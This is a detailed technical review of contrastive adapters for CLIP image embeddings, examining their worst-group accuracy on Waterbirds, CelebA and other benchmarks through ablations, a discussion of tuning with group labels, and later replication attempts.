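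Two of the rival methods build on a linear probe. WiSE-FT takes a weighted average of the probe and the zero-shot classifier, with the weight chosen on the validation data. Deep feature reweighting with inferred groups, called the reweighted probe below, retrains the probe on balanced groups. Zhang and Ré balanced the groups in two ways, by dropping examples from the larger one and by repeating examples from the smaller one, and the table gives the better result. All scores are worst-group accuracies.

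| Dataset | CLIP version | Zero-shot | Ordinary adapter | WiSE-FT | Reweighted probe | Contrastive adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 36.6% | 60.8% | 49.8% | 63.9% | 83.7% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 25.7% | 78.4% | 65.9% | 65.9% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 74.0% | 36.1% | 85.6% | 89.6% | 90.0% |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 62.1% | 36.7% | 80.0% | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Living-17 | ResNet-50 | 6.0% | 70.7% | 53.3% | 46.7% | 62.0% |
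| Living-17 | ViT-L/14 | 4.0% | 82.7% | 84.0% | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-10.02 | ResNet-50 | 39.1% | 68.8% | 58.2% | 45.0% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-10.02 | ViT-L/14 | 72.0% | 87.0% | 87.5% | 85.5% | 82.2% |

Zhang and Ré report two of the Waterbirds results for CLIP ResNet-50 inconsistently. In the main results, they attribute the reweighted probe's 63.9% to dropping examples, but in the appendix they attribute it to repeating them. The appendix also lists zero-shot accuracy as 49.8% instead of 36.6%. The 49.8% matches the WiSE-FT score, and the average accuracies match too. WiSE-FT can put all its weight on the zero-shot classifier, and Zhang and Ré found that no mixture beat zero-shot classification on Waterbirds. The WiSE-FT score is therefore probably that of zero-shot CLIP, perhaps with differently worded prompts. If 49.8% is the right baseline, contrastive adapting gained 33.9 points on Waterbirds,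 not 47.1.

### Where the lead comes from

With the ResNet-50 version, contrastive adapters averaged 74.1% across the four datasets. Zhang and Ré report a 12.4-point lead over WiSE-FT, which had the next best average, 61.7%. More than two-thirds of that lead came from Waterbirds, where the gap was 33.9 points, compared with 8.7 on Living-17, 4.4 on CelebA and 2.5 on CIFAR-10.02. With ViT-L/14 the average lead was only 4.1 points, and WiSE-FT did better on Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02.

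The ordinary adapter is a more informative comparison because it uses the same network and differs only in its training. With the ResNet-50 version, the contrastive adapter scored 15.0 points higher on average. It scored 22.9 points higher on Waterbirds and 53.9 higher on CelebA, but 8.7 lower on Living-17 and 8.1 lower on CIFAR-10.02.

Anyone with group labels for the validation data could also train several methods and keep the best one for each dataset. In the ResNet-50 comparison, the best scores average 73.3% without contrastive adapters and 78.3% with them included. For ViT-L/14, the average rises from 83.4% to 85.8%. Nearly all of the improvement came from Waterbirds. These figures are slightly optimistic because they use test scores to choose the best methods.

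Across the nine datasets, the contrastive adapter had higher worst-group accuracy than the ordinary adapter on all three with a spurious feature, including CivilComments. The ordinary adapter did better on all five image datasets without one: Living-17, Nonliving-26, FMoW and both CIFAR datasets. It scored 61.3% on Nonliving-26, compared with 55.3% for the contrastive adapter, and 68.2% on CIFAR-10.001, compared with 59.7%. On Amazon, the contrastive adapter led by less than the variation between seeds. Some of these gaps come from only a few images; the 8.7-point gap on Living-17, for example, is about four of the 50 test images in a subclass. But the ordinary adapter is unlikely to have led on all five image datasets by chance.

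Zhang and Ré emphasise that contrastive adapters beat zero-shot classification on all nine datasets, by 8.5 to 56.0 points. Much of that improvement came from training on labelled examples. The largest gain, 56.0 points, was on Living-17, where an ordinary adapter gained 64.7. Ordinary adapters also beat zero-shot classification on every dataset except CelebA, where they scored 37.9 points lower.

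### Contrastive loss or hard sampling?

Contrastive adapting adds a contrastive loss to ordinary training and uses the initial predictions to select examples, which Zhang and Ré call hard sampling. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, they tested each change with and without the other, using CLIP with a ResNet-50. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the standard deviation over three seeds.

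| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 | CIFAR-10.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (ordinary adapter) | 60.8 ± 0.9 | 36.1 ± 1.4 | 70.7 ± 0.9 | 68.8 ± 0.5 |
| Hard sampling only | 56.3 ± 1.5 | 84.5 ± 3.2 | 58.7 ± 4.9 | 58.5 ± 2.0 |
| Contrastive loss only | 75.2 ± 1.0 | 51.4 ± 5.9 | 67.4 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 1.2 |
| Both (contrastive adapter) | 83.7 ± 0.7 | 90.0 ± 0.4 | 62.0 ± 1.6 | 60.7 ± 1.7 |

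On CelebA, most of the gain came from hard sampling, which raised worst-group accuracy by 48.4 points without any contrastive loss. Adding the loss raised it another 5.5 points. This is consistent with the 89.6% reached by the reweighted probe, a linear classifier trained on rebalanced data. It also fits the earlier calculation that a classifier trained normally on CelebA requires much stronger evidence to label a man blond than to label a woman blond, because rebalancing changes the group counts that cause this difference.

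Even simpler rebalancing might have produced much of the gain. Only 14.9% of the CelebA training images show blond people. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* sampled blond and non-blond images equally, without trying to identify groups, and a fully trained ResNet-50 reached 82.9% on its worst CelebA group. Neither the main comparison nor the ablation includes an ordinary adapter trained on equally sampled classes. Testing one would help show how much of the 84.5% depends on finding the examples that the initial predictions got wrong.

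On Waterbirds, the contrastive loss mattered more than hard sampling. Alone, it raised worst-group accuracy by 14.4 points, while hard sampling alone lowered it by 4.5. Adding hard sampling to the contrastive loss raised accuracy by another 8.5 points. The contrastive loss may have helped more because the adapter learns more from pairing the few waterbirds on land than from repeating them.

Hard sampling alone cut average accuracy on Waterbirds from 96.0% to 81.4%. The two rare groups count for only 5% of this average, so accuracy on the common groups must have fallen by at least 13 points. Adding the contrastive loss brought the average back up to 89.4%.

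On Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02, hard sampling hurt with or without the contrastive loss. Zero-shot CLIP classifies about 87% of Living-17 pictures correctly, and hard sampling gives the remaining 13% or so half of the total weight in the cross-entropy batches. This helps if the errors come from a misleading background that the adapter can learn to ignore, but if the pictures are just difficult, it distorts the training data for little benefit. Zhang and Ré also suggest that random sampling may be better for these datasets. With random sampling, adapters trained with the contrastive loss scored slightly lower than ordinary adapters, by 3.3 and 1.9 points.

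Hard sampling appears to both determine which pairs the contrastive loss compares and rebalance the cross-entropy batches. The ablation doesn't separate these effects, so the 8.5-point gain from adding hard sampling to the contrastive loss on Waterbirds could come from either. In the earlier Correct-N-Contrast experiments, choosing pairs by class alone gave much worse results, which favours the choice of pairs as the explanation.

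*Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared a contrastive loss with reweighting in fully trained networks, using the true group labels. The contrastive loss, with Correct-N-Contrast's pairs, reached 90.0% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 87.4% on the worst CelebA group, compared with 89.2% and 88.5% for Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group method. The two approaches are therefore about equally good when the groups are known and the whole network is trained. The contrastive loss's large advantage on Waterbirds may depend on having imperfect inferred groups, a frozen model, or both.

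### Other encoders, smaller batches

Zhang and Ré tried five more pretrained models on Waterbirds, including two versions of CLOOB. The table lists them with the two versions of CLIP from the main comparison.

| Model | Zero-shot, worst group | Contrastive, worst group | Zero-shot, average | Contrastive, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 36.6% | 83.7% | 92.2% | 89.4% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 33.6% | 82.0% | 90.0% | 86.0% |
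| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 47.0% | 80.7% | 88.8% | 84.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 34.0% | 83.1% | 88.1% | 90.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 25.7% | 86.9% | 87.3% | 96.2% |
| CLOOB ResNet-50 | 41.6% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 86.8% |
| CLOOB ResNet-50x4 | 24.1% | 85.8% | 51.1% | 88.5% |

On the worst group in Waterbirds, the models' zero-shot scores ranged from 24.1% to 47.0%, and adapters raised them to between 80.7% and 86.9%. The two models with the lowest zero-shot scores had the highest scores after training. A poor zero-shot result on Waterbirds therefore does not reliably indicate how much an adapter can recover from the embeddings.

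The contrastive loss contributed to the gains with all five versions of CLIP. In a separate ablation, Zhang and Ré found that adding it to rebalanced cross-entropy raised worst-group accuracy by 17.9 points on average, ranging from 11.8 points for ViT-L/14 to 27.4 for ResNet-50. These tests used only Waterbirds, the dataset where the contrastive loss helped most.

Contrastive adapters usually compare each anchor with 2,048 positives and 2,048 negatives, but far fewer may be enough. Zhang and Ré tried smaller numbers on Waterbirds and CelebA and found only a weak tendency for larger numbers to do better. Even one positive and one negative per anchor substantially improved on zero-shot classification. Using fewer samples could probably reduce training compute a great deal. But hard sampling alone also beats zero-shot classification on both datasets, so the single-pair result doesn't show how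 much of the contrastive loss's own benefit remains with so few samples.

The paper also tested whether the embeddings needed transforming at all, by giving each test picture the class of the training picture with the most similar embedding. This scored 39.9% on the worst Waterbirds group and 19.4% on the worst CelebA group, so a picture's nearest neighbour often belongs to the wrong class when a spurious feature is present. This method requires no training, yet on Living-17 it scored 64.0%, slightly above the contrastive adapter's 62.0%.

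### How they compare with fully trained networks

Zhang and Ré also compared their adapters with published results for methods that train an entire ResNet-50.

| Method | What it trains | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Whole network | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Equal sampling of classes | Whole network | 86.1% | 82.9% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | Whole network | 88.5% | 88.8% |
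| Spread Spurious Attribute | Whole network | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| Contrastive adapter, CLIP ResNet-50 | Adapter | 83.7% | 90.0% |
| Contrastive adapter, CLIP ViT-L/14 | Adapter | 86.9% | 84.6% |

Contrastive adapters were reported as 2.1 points behind the best method on Waterbirds and 0.2 points ahead on CelebA, but those results come from different versions of CLIP. The ResNet-50 version was 5.3 points behind on Waterbirds, and the ViT-L/14 version was 5.2 points behind on CelebA. No single version of CLIP matched the best retrained network on both datasets.

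Spread Spurious Attribute, Nam and colleagues' method, makes fuller use of the validation group labels. It trains a network on them to predict the spurious feature, labels the training data with the network's predictions, and then trains a classifier with Sagawa and colleagues' method. Its CelebA score had a standard deviation of 1.28 points over three seeds, more than six times the contrastive adapter's lead over it. With a tenth of the validation labels, it scored 90.0% on CelebA, the same as the contrastive adapter.

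The comparison also changes the starting model along with the training method. The retrained networks started from ImageNet weights, while the adapters used CLIP, which was trained on far more images. An adapter that matches a retrained network is useful to someone who already has CLIP embeddings, but the match isn't evidence that contrastive adapting is a better training method, because CLIP may have made the task easier.

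Retrained networks have since improved on Waterbirds. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) reaches 89.5% on the worst group without group labels for training or tuning. It generates extra images for under-represented clusters, then retrains the last layer on a balanced set of generated images. Among the earlier methods it lists, the highest scores are 93.0%, from DDB, which also generates images, and 92.9%, from deep feature reweighting with true group labels. CelebA scores have changed less. SAGE reaches 85.7%, and the best score in its comparison is 88.9%, from Sagawa and colleagues' method. The contrastive adapter's 90.0% is still higher, but its lead over 88.9% is only about two photographs if blond men are the worst group.

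### Training on 100 pictures

Because an adapter has few weights to train, it might need less data than a full network. Zhang and Ré tested this by shrinking the Waterbirds training set while keeping the proportions of the four groups. A set of 100 pictures has about 73 landbirds on land, 22 waterbirds on water, 4 landbirds on water and 1 waterbird on land.

The original paper reports that a contrastive adapter trained on 100 pictures beat Spread Spurious Attribute by 42.6 points on the worst group, and that one trained on 250 beat it by 25.9. It also reports that, with 100 pictures, the adapter scored 20.8 points above zero-shot CLIP and the network retrained with Spread Spurious Attribute scored 17.6 points below it. Those two figures imply a lead of 38.4 points, not 42.6, so at least one of the three is wrong or uses a different baseline, though the lead is very large either way.

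Much of the gain probably comes from CLIP. The rival method had to adjust a whole network pretrained on ImageNet using 100 pictures, while the adapter started from embeddings that already separated many kinds of bird. The published experiment compares only the contrastive adapter, the retrained network and zero-shot classification, so it doesn't show whether the contrastive loss itself reduces the amount of data needed. A comparison with an ordinary adapter trained on the same 100 pictures would show this.

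The total amount of labelled data may also have been much larger than 100 pictures. Zhang and Ré describe shrinking only the training set, and the full validation set has 1,199 pictures, including 133 from the rare group, waterbirds on land. If they used the full validation set to choose the settings and the stopping point, the adapter benefited from many more labelled pictures of that group than the one it was trained on.

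### The cost in average accuracy

Contrastive adapters had lower average accuracy than ordinary adapters in all eight comparisons. The gap ranged from 3.1 points on Living-17 to 6.6 on Waterbirds with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, and from 0.7 points on Living-17 to 3.8 on CelebA with ViT-L/14. Contrastive adapters had higher average accuracy than zero-shot classification in seven of the eight cases, and lower average accuracy only with the ResNet-50 version on Waterbirds.

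Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how common the rare groups are when the classifier is in use. On Waterbirds with the ResNet-50 version, the ordinary adapter makes 4.0 errors per 100 pictures at the training proportions, and the contrastive adapter makes 10.6. Suppose that each adapter's accuracy on both rare groups equals its worst-group accuracy. The averages then imply that the ordinary adapter gets 97.9% of the common groups right and the contrastive adapter 89.7%. If $s$ is the share of pictures from the rare groups, the two adapters make equally many errors when

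$$97.9(1-s) + 60.8s = 89.7(1-s) + 83.7s$$

which gives $s \approx 0.26$. The contrastive adapter would make fewer errors overall only if birds on the "wrong" background made up more than about 26% of the pictures, compared with 5% in the training data. For ViT-L/14 the same calculation gives about 20%. Below those shares, the case for contrastive adapting has to be that errors on the rare groups are more costly, or that it is unfair for one group to bear so many of them.

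A classifier can also trade average accuracy for worst-group accuracy after training, which a single pair of scores doesn't show. Zhang and Ré examined this for WiSE-FT by varying the weight on the linear probe. The contrastive adapter had higher worst-group accuracy than any of the resulting mixtures on all four datasets. It also offered a better trade-off on CelebA, Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02, but on Waterbirds its higher worst-group accuracy came with lower average accuracy.

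They did not vary the ordinary adapter in a similar way, which could matter a lot on CelebA. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) rescales a trained model's class scores to trade average accuracy against worst-group accuracy, and summarises the results as "robust coverage". On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues' method beats ordinary training by only about 5 points in worst-group robust coverage. The difference in worst-group accuracy is 41.3 points in Nam and colleagues' results, which use one fixed setting for each model. So most of the apparent advantage comes from differences in the models' thresholds for predicting "blond". The contrastive adapter's 53.9-point lead over the ordinary adapter on CelebA could shrink in the same way if that threshold were adjusted for both.

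## Can the method find the failing group without group labels?

The method can find part of the failing group by using an initial model's errors as a rough guide, but Zhang and Ré still used group labels in the validation data to tune it.

### Errors as a stand-in for a group

If a model relies on the background, most of the pictures it misclassifies will have backgrounds that suggest the wrong class. The misclassified pictures form an inferred group, which is a guess at group membership made without group labels.

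*Just Train Twice* uses a simple form of the idea. A first network trains for a limited number of epochs, and the training pictures it gets wrong become the "error set". A second network then trains on all the data, with the error set repeated many times. The first network's training has to stop early, because a fully trained network would memorise the exceptions and leave the error set empty. On Waterbirds, the second network did well when the first had trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and worse when the first had trained for far fewer or far more. A frozen CLIP model avoids this memorisation because it never trained on the Waterbirds labels.

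In Correct-N-Contrast, Zhang and colleagues treated the first network's prediction as a guess at the spurious feature. If the network classifies a waterbird as a landbird, the background is probably land. This gives every picture, not just the misclassified ones, an inferred background. Contrastive adapting combines the two approaches.

### How much of the group do the errors contain?

Let $E$ be the set of training examples that the initial model gets wrong, and $G$ the worst group. Then

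$$\text{recall} = \frac{|E\cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|E\cap G|}{|E|}$$

Recall is the share of the worst group that appears among the model's errors, and precision is the share of the errors that belong to that group. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pictures are in the worst group, and the model gets 50 pictures wrong, 15 of them from that group. Recall is 15/20, or 75%, and precision is 15/50, or 30%. The group is 2% of the data but 30% of the errors, so it is 15 times as common among the errors as in the data overall.

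Recall defined this way is the initial model's error rate on the group, so it falls as the model's accuracy on the group rises.

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues measured both quantities on the Waterbirds training set with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. They compared their own method with zero-shot errors, which they say contrastive adapters use, and with the errors used by Just Train Twice. Their method removes class information from the embeddings, so a classifier trained on what remains relies more on the background. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and the group's 56 pictures.

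| Source of the errors | Recall | Precision | Waterbirds on land found | Pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 46.4% | 15.6% | 26 | about 167 |
| Just Train Twice | 78.6% | 24.1% | 44 | about 183 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 80.4% | 44.3% | 45 | about 102 |

Using zero-shot errors to flag pictures missed 30 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but this group was still 13 times as common among the flagged pictures as in the whole training set.

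Precision is harder to interpret than recall. A rule that followed the background perfectly would flag all 56 waterbirds on land, but also the 184 landbirds on water, so its precision would be only 23.3%. Yet contrastive adapting needs exactly those 240 pictures as anchors. Zhu and colleagues' precision of 44.3% is higher, so either their method misses most of the landbirds on water, or they counted only the flagged waterbirds. It is unclear from their definition which explanation is right.

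### Why did the adapter do well anyway?

A contrastive adapter scored 83.7% on the worst Waterbirds group, almost the same as the 84.3% that Zhu and colleagues reached with much better recall. The main reason to doubt this comparison is that the adapter's recall and its 83.7% probably come from different initial predictions. Zhang and Ré used clustering for Waterbirds and CelebA, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured zero-shot errors. The worst-group and average accuracies that Zhu and colleagues report for the adapter match the original ones to the decimal, so they presumably copied those scores instead of training an adapter from the errors they had measured.

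The clusters may have found the failing group better than zero-shot predictions did. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of a network trained in the ordinary way on Waterbirds, the clusters matched the true backgrounds more closely than the network's own predictions did. They also report that their initial model predicted the background with 94.7% accuracy, but this is weak evidence if they measured it on the training data. In that data, 95% of the birds match their background, so a perfect bird classifier that ignored the background would still score 95%. Neither result involves CLIP's embeddings, so the recall behind the published 83.7% remains unknown.

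Clustering is preferable on CelebA because it could find more of the blond men than zero-shot errors can. Zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-50 classifies at least 74.0% of every group correctly, so its errors include at most about 26% of the blond men, assuming similar accuracy on the training and test data. If the two clusters separated men from women, all the blond men would be in the cluster matched to "not blond", and recall would be 100%.

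The wording of the class phrases also affects recall. Zhu and colleagues used the phrase "a type of bird, a photo of a …" and got a zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 54.2%, which fits a recall of 46.4%. Zhang and Ré used a different phrase and reported a worst-group accuracy of 36.6%. If waterbirds on land were the worst group there too, the zero-shot errors would have included about 63% of that group. The 46.4% recall is therefore specific to one model and one phrase.

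Waterbirds is also a forgiving test of group-finding. In the original ablation, using the initial errors added only 8.5 points to what the contrastive loss achieved alone, compared with 38.6 on CelebA. Zhu and colleagues found a similar difference when they varied the inferred groups in their own method:

| Groups used in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred without removing class information | 81.6% | 70.0% | 89.2% |
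| Inferred after removing it | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| True group labels | 86.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

Identifying the groups better raised worst-group accuracy by 21.1 points on CelebA but only 2.7 on Waterbirds. Using the true group labels added at most another 2.5 points on any of the three datasets.

The mix of groups in the error set seems to matter more than the specific pictures in it. *Just Train Twice* tested this by replacing every picture in its Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. About half of that error set was waterbirds on water, a common group. Removing them lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class and repeating them helped balance the classes. A contrastive adapter wouldn't get this benefit, because it rebalances only within each class.

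False alarms do more damage when the rare groups are tiny. Zhang and colleagues randomly replaced some of the true colour labels in a set of coloured digits, 99.5% of which had the usual colour for their class. With 1% replaced, false alarms already outnumbered the real exceptions, and Correct-N-Contrast's worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% to 76.5%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 61.3%. Just Train Twice, which doesn't use contrastive training, fell further, from 78.4% to 53.8%.

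### Where group labels still come in

Zhang and Ré needed group labels for every choice they made on the validation data, from the wording of the class phrases to which epoch to stop at. Nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay, two kinds of initial prediction and up to 100 epochs could give 1,800 versions of a Waterbirds adapter to choose from, even before varying the positives and negatives. The labels therefore strongly influence the final adapter.

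Correct-N-Contrast also uses group labels in the validation data to choose its initial network. Zhang and colleagues wanted a network that relied heavily on the spurious feature, so they picked the one with the largest gap between average and worst-group validation accuracy.

Without these labels, results can be much worse. *Just Train Twice* reports that its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA when its settings were chosen by average validation accuracy instead. Ordinary training with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy did better, at 72.6% and 47.2%. Two other methods that train without group labels lost between 14 and 53 points when tuned by average accuracy. Choosing by average accuracy typically led to longer training and weaker penalties on large weights, which make it easier for a network to memorise the exceptions.

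Zhang and Ré tuned every method with group labels, so their results don't show how much worst-group accuracy a contrastive adapter would lose without them. It might lose less than a full network, since frozen embeddings limit what training can change. But a badly trained adapter can still fail, as the ordinary adapter did on CelebA, where its worst-group accuracy was 36.1% even with group labels for tuning.

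Relying on validation labels was still standard in late 2025. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that every method in its comparison used group information to select the final model. Zhu and colleagues also picked the best epoch by worst-group validation accuracy. They tuned the strength of their correction for group size as well, but leaving it at its theoretical value of 1 lowered the score by only 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 1.0 on MetaShift, and did not lower it on CelebA. BAR has no validation set, so they used the last epoch there.

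Group labels don't guarantee a good choice of settings either. In simulations with only 260 training points, *ShakyPrepend* (2026) found that choosing settings by worst-group loss could produce a higher worst-group loss than choosing by total loss, because the estimate of worst-group loss was so noisy. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found a similar problem in image datasets with many groups, where averaging the three worst groups was a better guide than the single worst one.

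### Choosing a model without any group labels

Without group labels, the obvious option is to infer groups in the validation data too. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) assigned validation images to clusters found in the training data, then chose the settings with the highest accuracy on the worst-performing cluster-based group.

*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) instead used a deliberately simple classifier as the guide. For Waterbirds and CelebA, its selection score for a model $f$ was

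$$\min_{y,\,b}\ \text{accuracy of } f \text{ on } \{x : \text{true class} = y,\ \text{simple classifier predicts } b\}$$

On Waterbirds this gives four inferred groups. One contains the waterbirds that the simple classifier misclassifies as landbirds, which should mostly be waterbirds on land. A model that also misclassifies these birds can still have high average accuracy, but it can't score well on this measure. The same classifier also guided training, so the method used no group labels at any stage.

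Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, found the exceptions after training had finished, when the network classified nearly all of them correctly. A network tends to fit the common pictures with a shared rule and memorise the exceptions one by one, which makes its answers on the exceptions fragile. Kumar applied a fixed disturbance to each training picture and flagged the pictures whose predictions changed. This takes two passes through the network per picture and doesn't require choosing an early stopping epoch. It wouldn't work directly on zero-shot CLIP, which has not memorised the Waterbirds labels, but someone could try it on a trained adapter.

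| Work | Dataset | Worst group, no group labels | Worst group, with group labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* | Waterbirds | 86.1% | 90.5% | 4.4 |
| *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* | CelebA | 86.5% | 88.1% | 1.6 |
| Kumar | Waterbirds | 80.8% | 85.8% | 5.0 |

These differences only roughly measure the effect of having no group labels. In the first two rows, the result with labels comes from a different method, which used them only for validation. The 86.5% on CelebA also has a standard deviation of 3.7 points over five seeds, more than twice the difference. Kumar's comparison replaces the detected exceptions with true group labels. Still, all three differences are far smaller than the 24 and 40 points that Just Train Twice lost when tuned by average accuracy.

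*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) also addresses the noise in such estimates. Its method refines a model over several rounds and stops when accuracy on the worst inferred group falls more than 1.96 standard errors below the best so far. With a best accuracy of 82% and 133 validation examples in that group, accuracy would have to fall by more than 6.5 points for the method to stop.

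A selection rule that doesn't target the worst group can sharply lower that group's accuracy. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) tested a rule without group labels that raised average accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 12.6 points (confidence interval 3.7 to 21.6). The paper recommends using group labels, or a well-justified proxy, whenever worst-group accuracy is the goal.

Without group labels, one could sort the validation pictures by class and by the method's own clusters, then use these as proxy groups when selecting a contrastive adapter. But if the clusters reflected something other than the spurious feature, such as lighting, the selection would favor adapters that do well on the wrong group. The scores also couldn't be used to choose between clustering and zero-shot predictions, because each would be scored on a different set of groups.

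Labelling a small sample may be more reliable. *Just Train Twice* kept its full Waterbirds accuracy with 119 labelled validation pictures, but its accuracy fell to 76.0% with half as many. Those 119 came from the balanced validation set, so they included about 13 waterbirds on land. To find that many in data like the training set, someone would have to look through about 1,100 pictures and know in advance that the background was the problem.

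## Did the gains hold up in later tests?

Other researchers reproduced the gains when they followed Zhang and Ré's settings, but not always when they changed those settings. In 2024, two teams retrained contrastive adapters on Waterbirds and CelebA as baselines for their own methods. Dehdashtian and colleagues came within 2 points of all four original scores. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues) reported one score close to the original and three that were lower, by up to 26 points. The table gives the adapter's worst-group accuracy, with the standard deviation over training runs where available.

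| CLIP version | Dataset | Zhang and Ré | Dehdashtian and colleagues | You and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 83.7 ± 0.7 | 82.5 ± 0.9 | 69.9 |
| ResNet-50 | CelebA | 90.0 ± 0.4 | 88.4 ± 1.7 | 64.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds | 86.9 ± 1.6 | 85.3 ± 2.3 | 86.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | CelebA | 84.6 | 83.9 ± 1.1 | 76.1 |

The contrastive adapter's lead over an ordinary adapter also held up when Dehdashtian and colleagues re-ran the test. With the ResNet-50 version, the lead was 19.5 points on Waterbirds and 46.5 on CelebA, down from 22.9 and 53.9 originally.

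Zhang and Ré found that the contrastive adapter slightly outperformed the reweighted probe on CelebA with both versions of CLIP, but this result did not hold up in Dehdashtian and colleagues' re-run. The probe led by 1.5 points with ResNet-50, and the two tied at 83.9% with ViT-L/14. The probe also took about an eighth as long to train, so there is little reason to prefer the adapter on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the adapter still led by at least 16 points.

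### Why did the other re-run score lower?

You and colleagues changed several things at once:

| Setting | Zhang and Ré | You and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001, the best of three | 0.00001 for every method |
| Weight decay | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| Maximum epochs | 100 on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA | 100 |
| Larger CLIP model | ViT-L/14 | ViT-L/14 for 336-pixel images |
| Part trained | A new two-layer adapter | CLIP's projection layer |

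The last step in CLIP's image encoder is a projection layer, which turns the encoder's internal features into an embedding. You et al. describe training only this layer for every method, so it is unclear whether their contrastive adapter had its own two-layer network. Both teams picked the final model by worst-group accuracy on the validation data, so the selection criterion can't explain the difference.

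The most suspicious change is the learning rate, which is a hundred times smaller than Zhang and Ré's. They also tried 0.00001, but chose 0.001 for every dataset. A very small rate suits a projection layer that already works, but an adapter that starts from random weights needs larger steps or more of them.

The Waterbirds result with ResNet-50 looks like unfinished training. Average accuracy was 70.5% and worst-group accuracy was 69.9%, while zero-shot CLIP averaged 90.8% in the same experiments. Because the first two figures are so close, accuracy on landbirds on land, the most common group, can't have been higher than about 72%. A classifier misled by the background would have done well on that group and badly on the rare ones.

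However, the same learning rate gave 86.1% with the larger model, so it can't be the whole explanation. Every method in the study scored poorly with ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group method reached only 75.1% with true group labels for training, and the best of the four methods that used those labels reached 77.5%. Zhang and Ré's adapter had earlier scored 83.7% without them. The setup used by You and colleagues therefore seems to have lowered the scores of all the methods, so the 69.9% is weak evidence against contrastive adapting in particular.

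The drop on CelebA needs a different explanation. With ResNet-50, the adapter's average accuracy was 90.2%, close to the original 90.7%, so it had learned the task. But its worst-group accuracy was 26 points lower than the original result, while Sagawa and colleagues' method reached 84.1% in the same setup. On CelebA, Zhang and Ré used clustering to choose which examples to give extra weight. If You and colleagues used zero-shot errors instead, they would have found only about a third of the blond men. That could help explain the drop, but confirming it would require a run that changed only the initial predictions.

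In the re-run, You et al. tested both versions of CLIP on five datasets, including chest X-rays and coloured digits. The contrastive adapter beat ordinary training in all ten comparisons and zero-shot classification in eight. The two exceptions were CelebA and MetaShift with ResNet-50, where it scored less than 2 points below zero-shot CLIP. Zhang and Ré's finding that contrastive adapters consistently beat zero-shot classification therefore depends on the setup.

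### Where do later tables get their numbers?

Later papers often copy scores instead of training the adapter again, so a number that appears in several tables may come from a single experiment. *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists Waterbirds and CelebA scores identical to the original paper's, to the decimal. Zhu and colleagues' 2025 comparison appears to combine two sources, since its adapter scores match Zhang and Ré's on Waterbirds, CelebA and Living-17 and You and colleagues' on MetaShift. Neither the Yang paper nor the Zhu paper adds a replication on the main benchmarks.

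Comparing scores from different sources can change the size of a lead, and even which method is ahead. In Zhu et al.'s table, the contrastive adapter beats Just Train Twice by 22.0 points on Waterbirds with ResNet-50. But the Just Train Twice score comes from a re-run by You et al. that produced lower scores, and in that re-run the adapter led by 8.2 points. You et al.'s own method beat the adapter by 7.0 points when they trained both, but it trails by 6.8 points in tables that use the adapter's original score.

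Some copied scores may also have the wrong label. For Just Train Twice on Living-17, Zhu and colleagues give worst-group accuracies of 44.0% and 78.7% with the two versions of CLIP. Zhang and Ré reported the same worst-group and average accuracies for the reweighted probe with repeated examples. Both methods repeat examples that an earlier classifier got wrong, but Zhang and Ré did not present theirs as Just Train Twice.

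Yang and colleagues did run one new test. They kept CelebA's hair-colour task but replaced gender with other attributes when defining the groups. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, they got these worst-group accuracies:

| Attribute | Zero-shot | Contrastive adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Chubby | 61.9% | 81.0% |
| Wearing a hat | 61.9% | 84.6% |
| Age | 77.9% | 87.7% |

These gains suggest that the method can help with more than the gender gap in CelebA. The three tests are not independent, though, because contrastive adapting never uses the attribute during training, so the adapters should differ only in the validation labels used to select them. The "chubby" result may also be based on very few images. Its scores of 61.9% and 81.0% match 13 and 17 out of 21, so if the group has only 21 test images, the gain is four images. The identical zero-shot scores for "chubby" and "wearing a hat" could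 be a coincidence or a copying error.

All three teams that trained the adapter again used CLIP, which dates from 2021. The only other image model in the original study was CLOOB, from the same year. It is unclear how well the method works on newer families such as SigLIP2, whose larger versions often did worse than smaller ones on UrbanCars.

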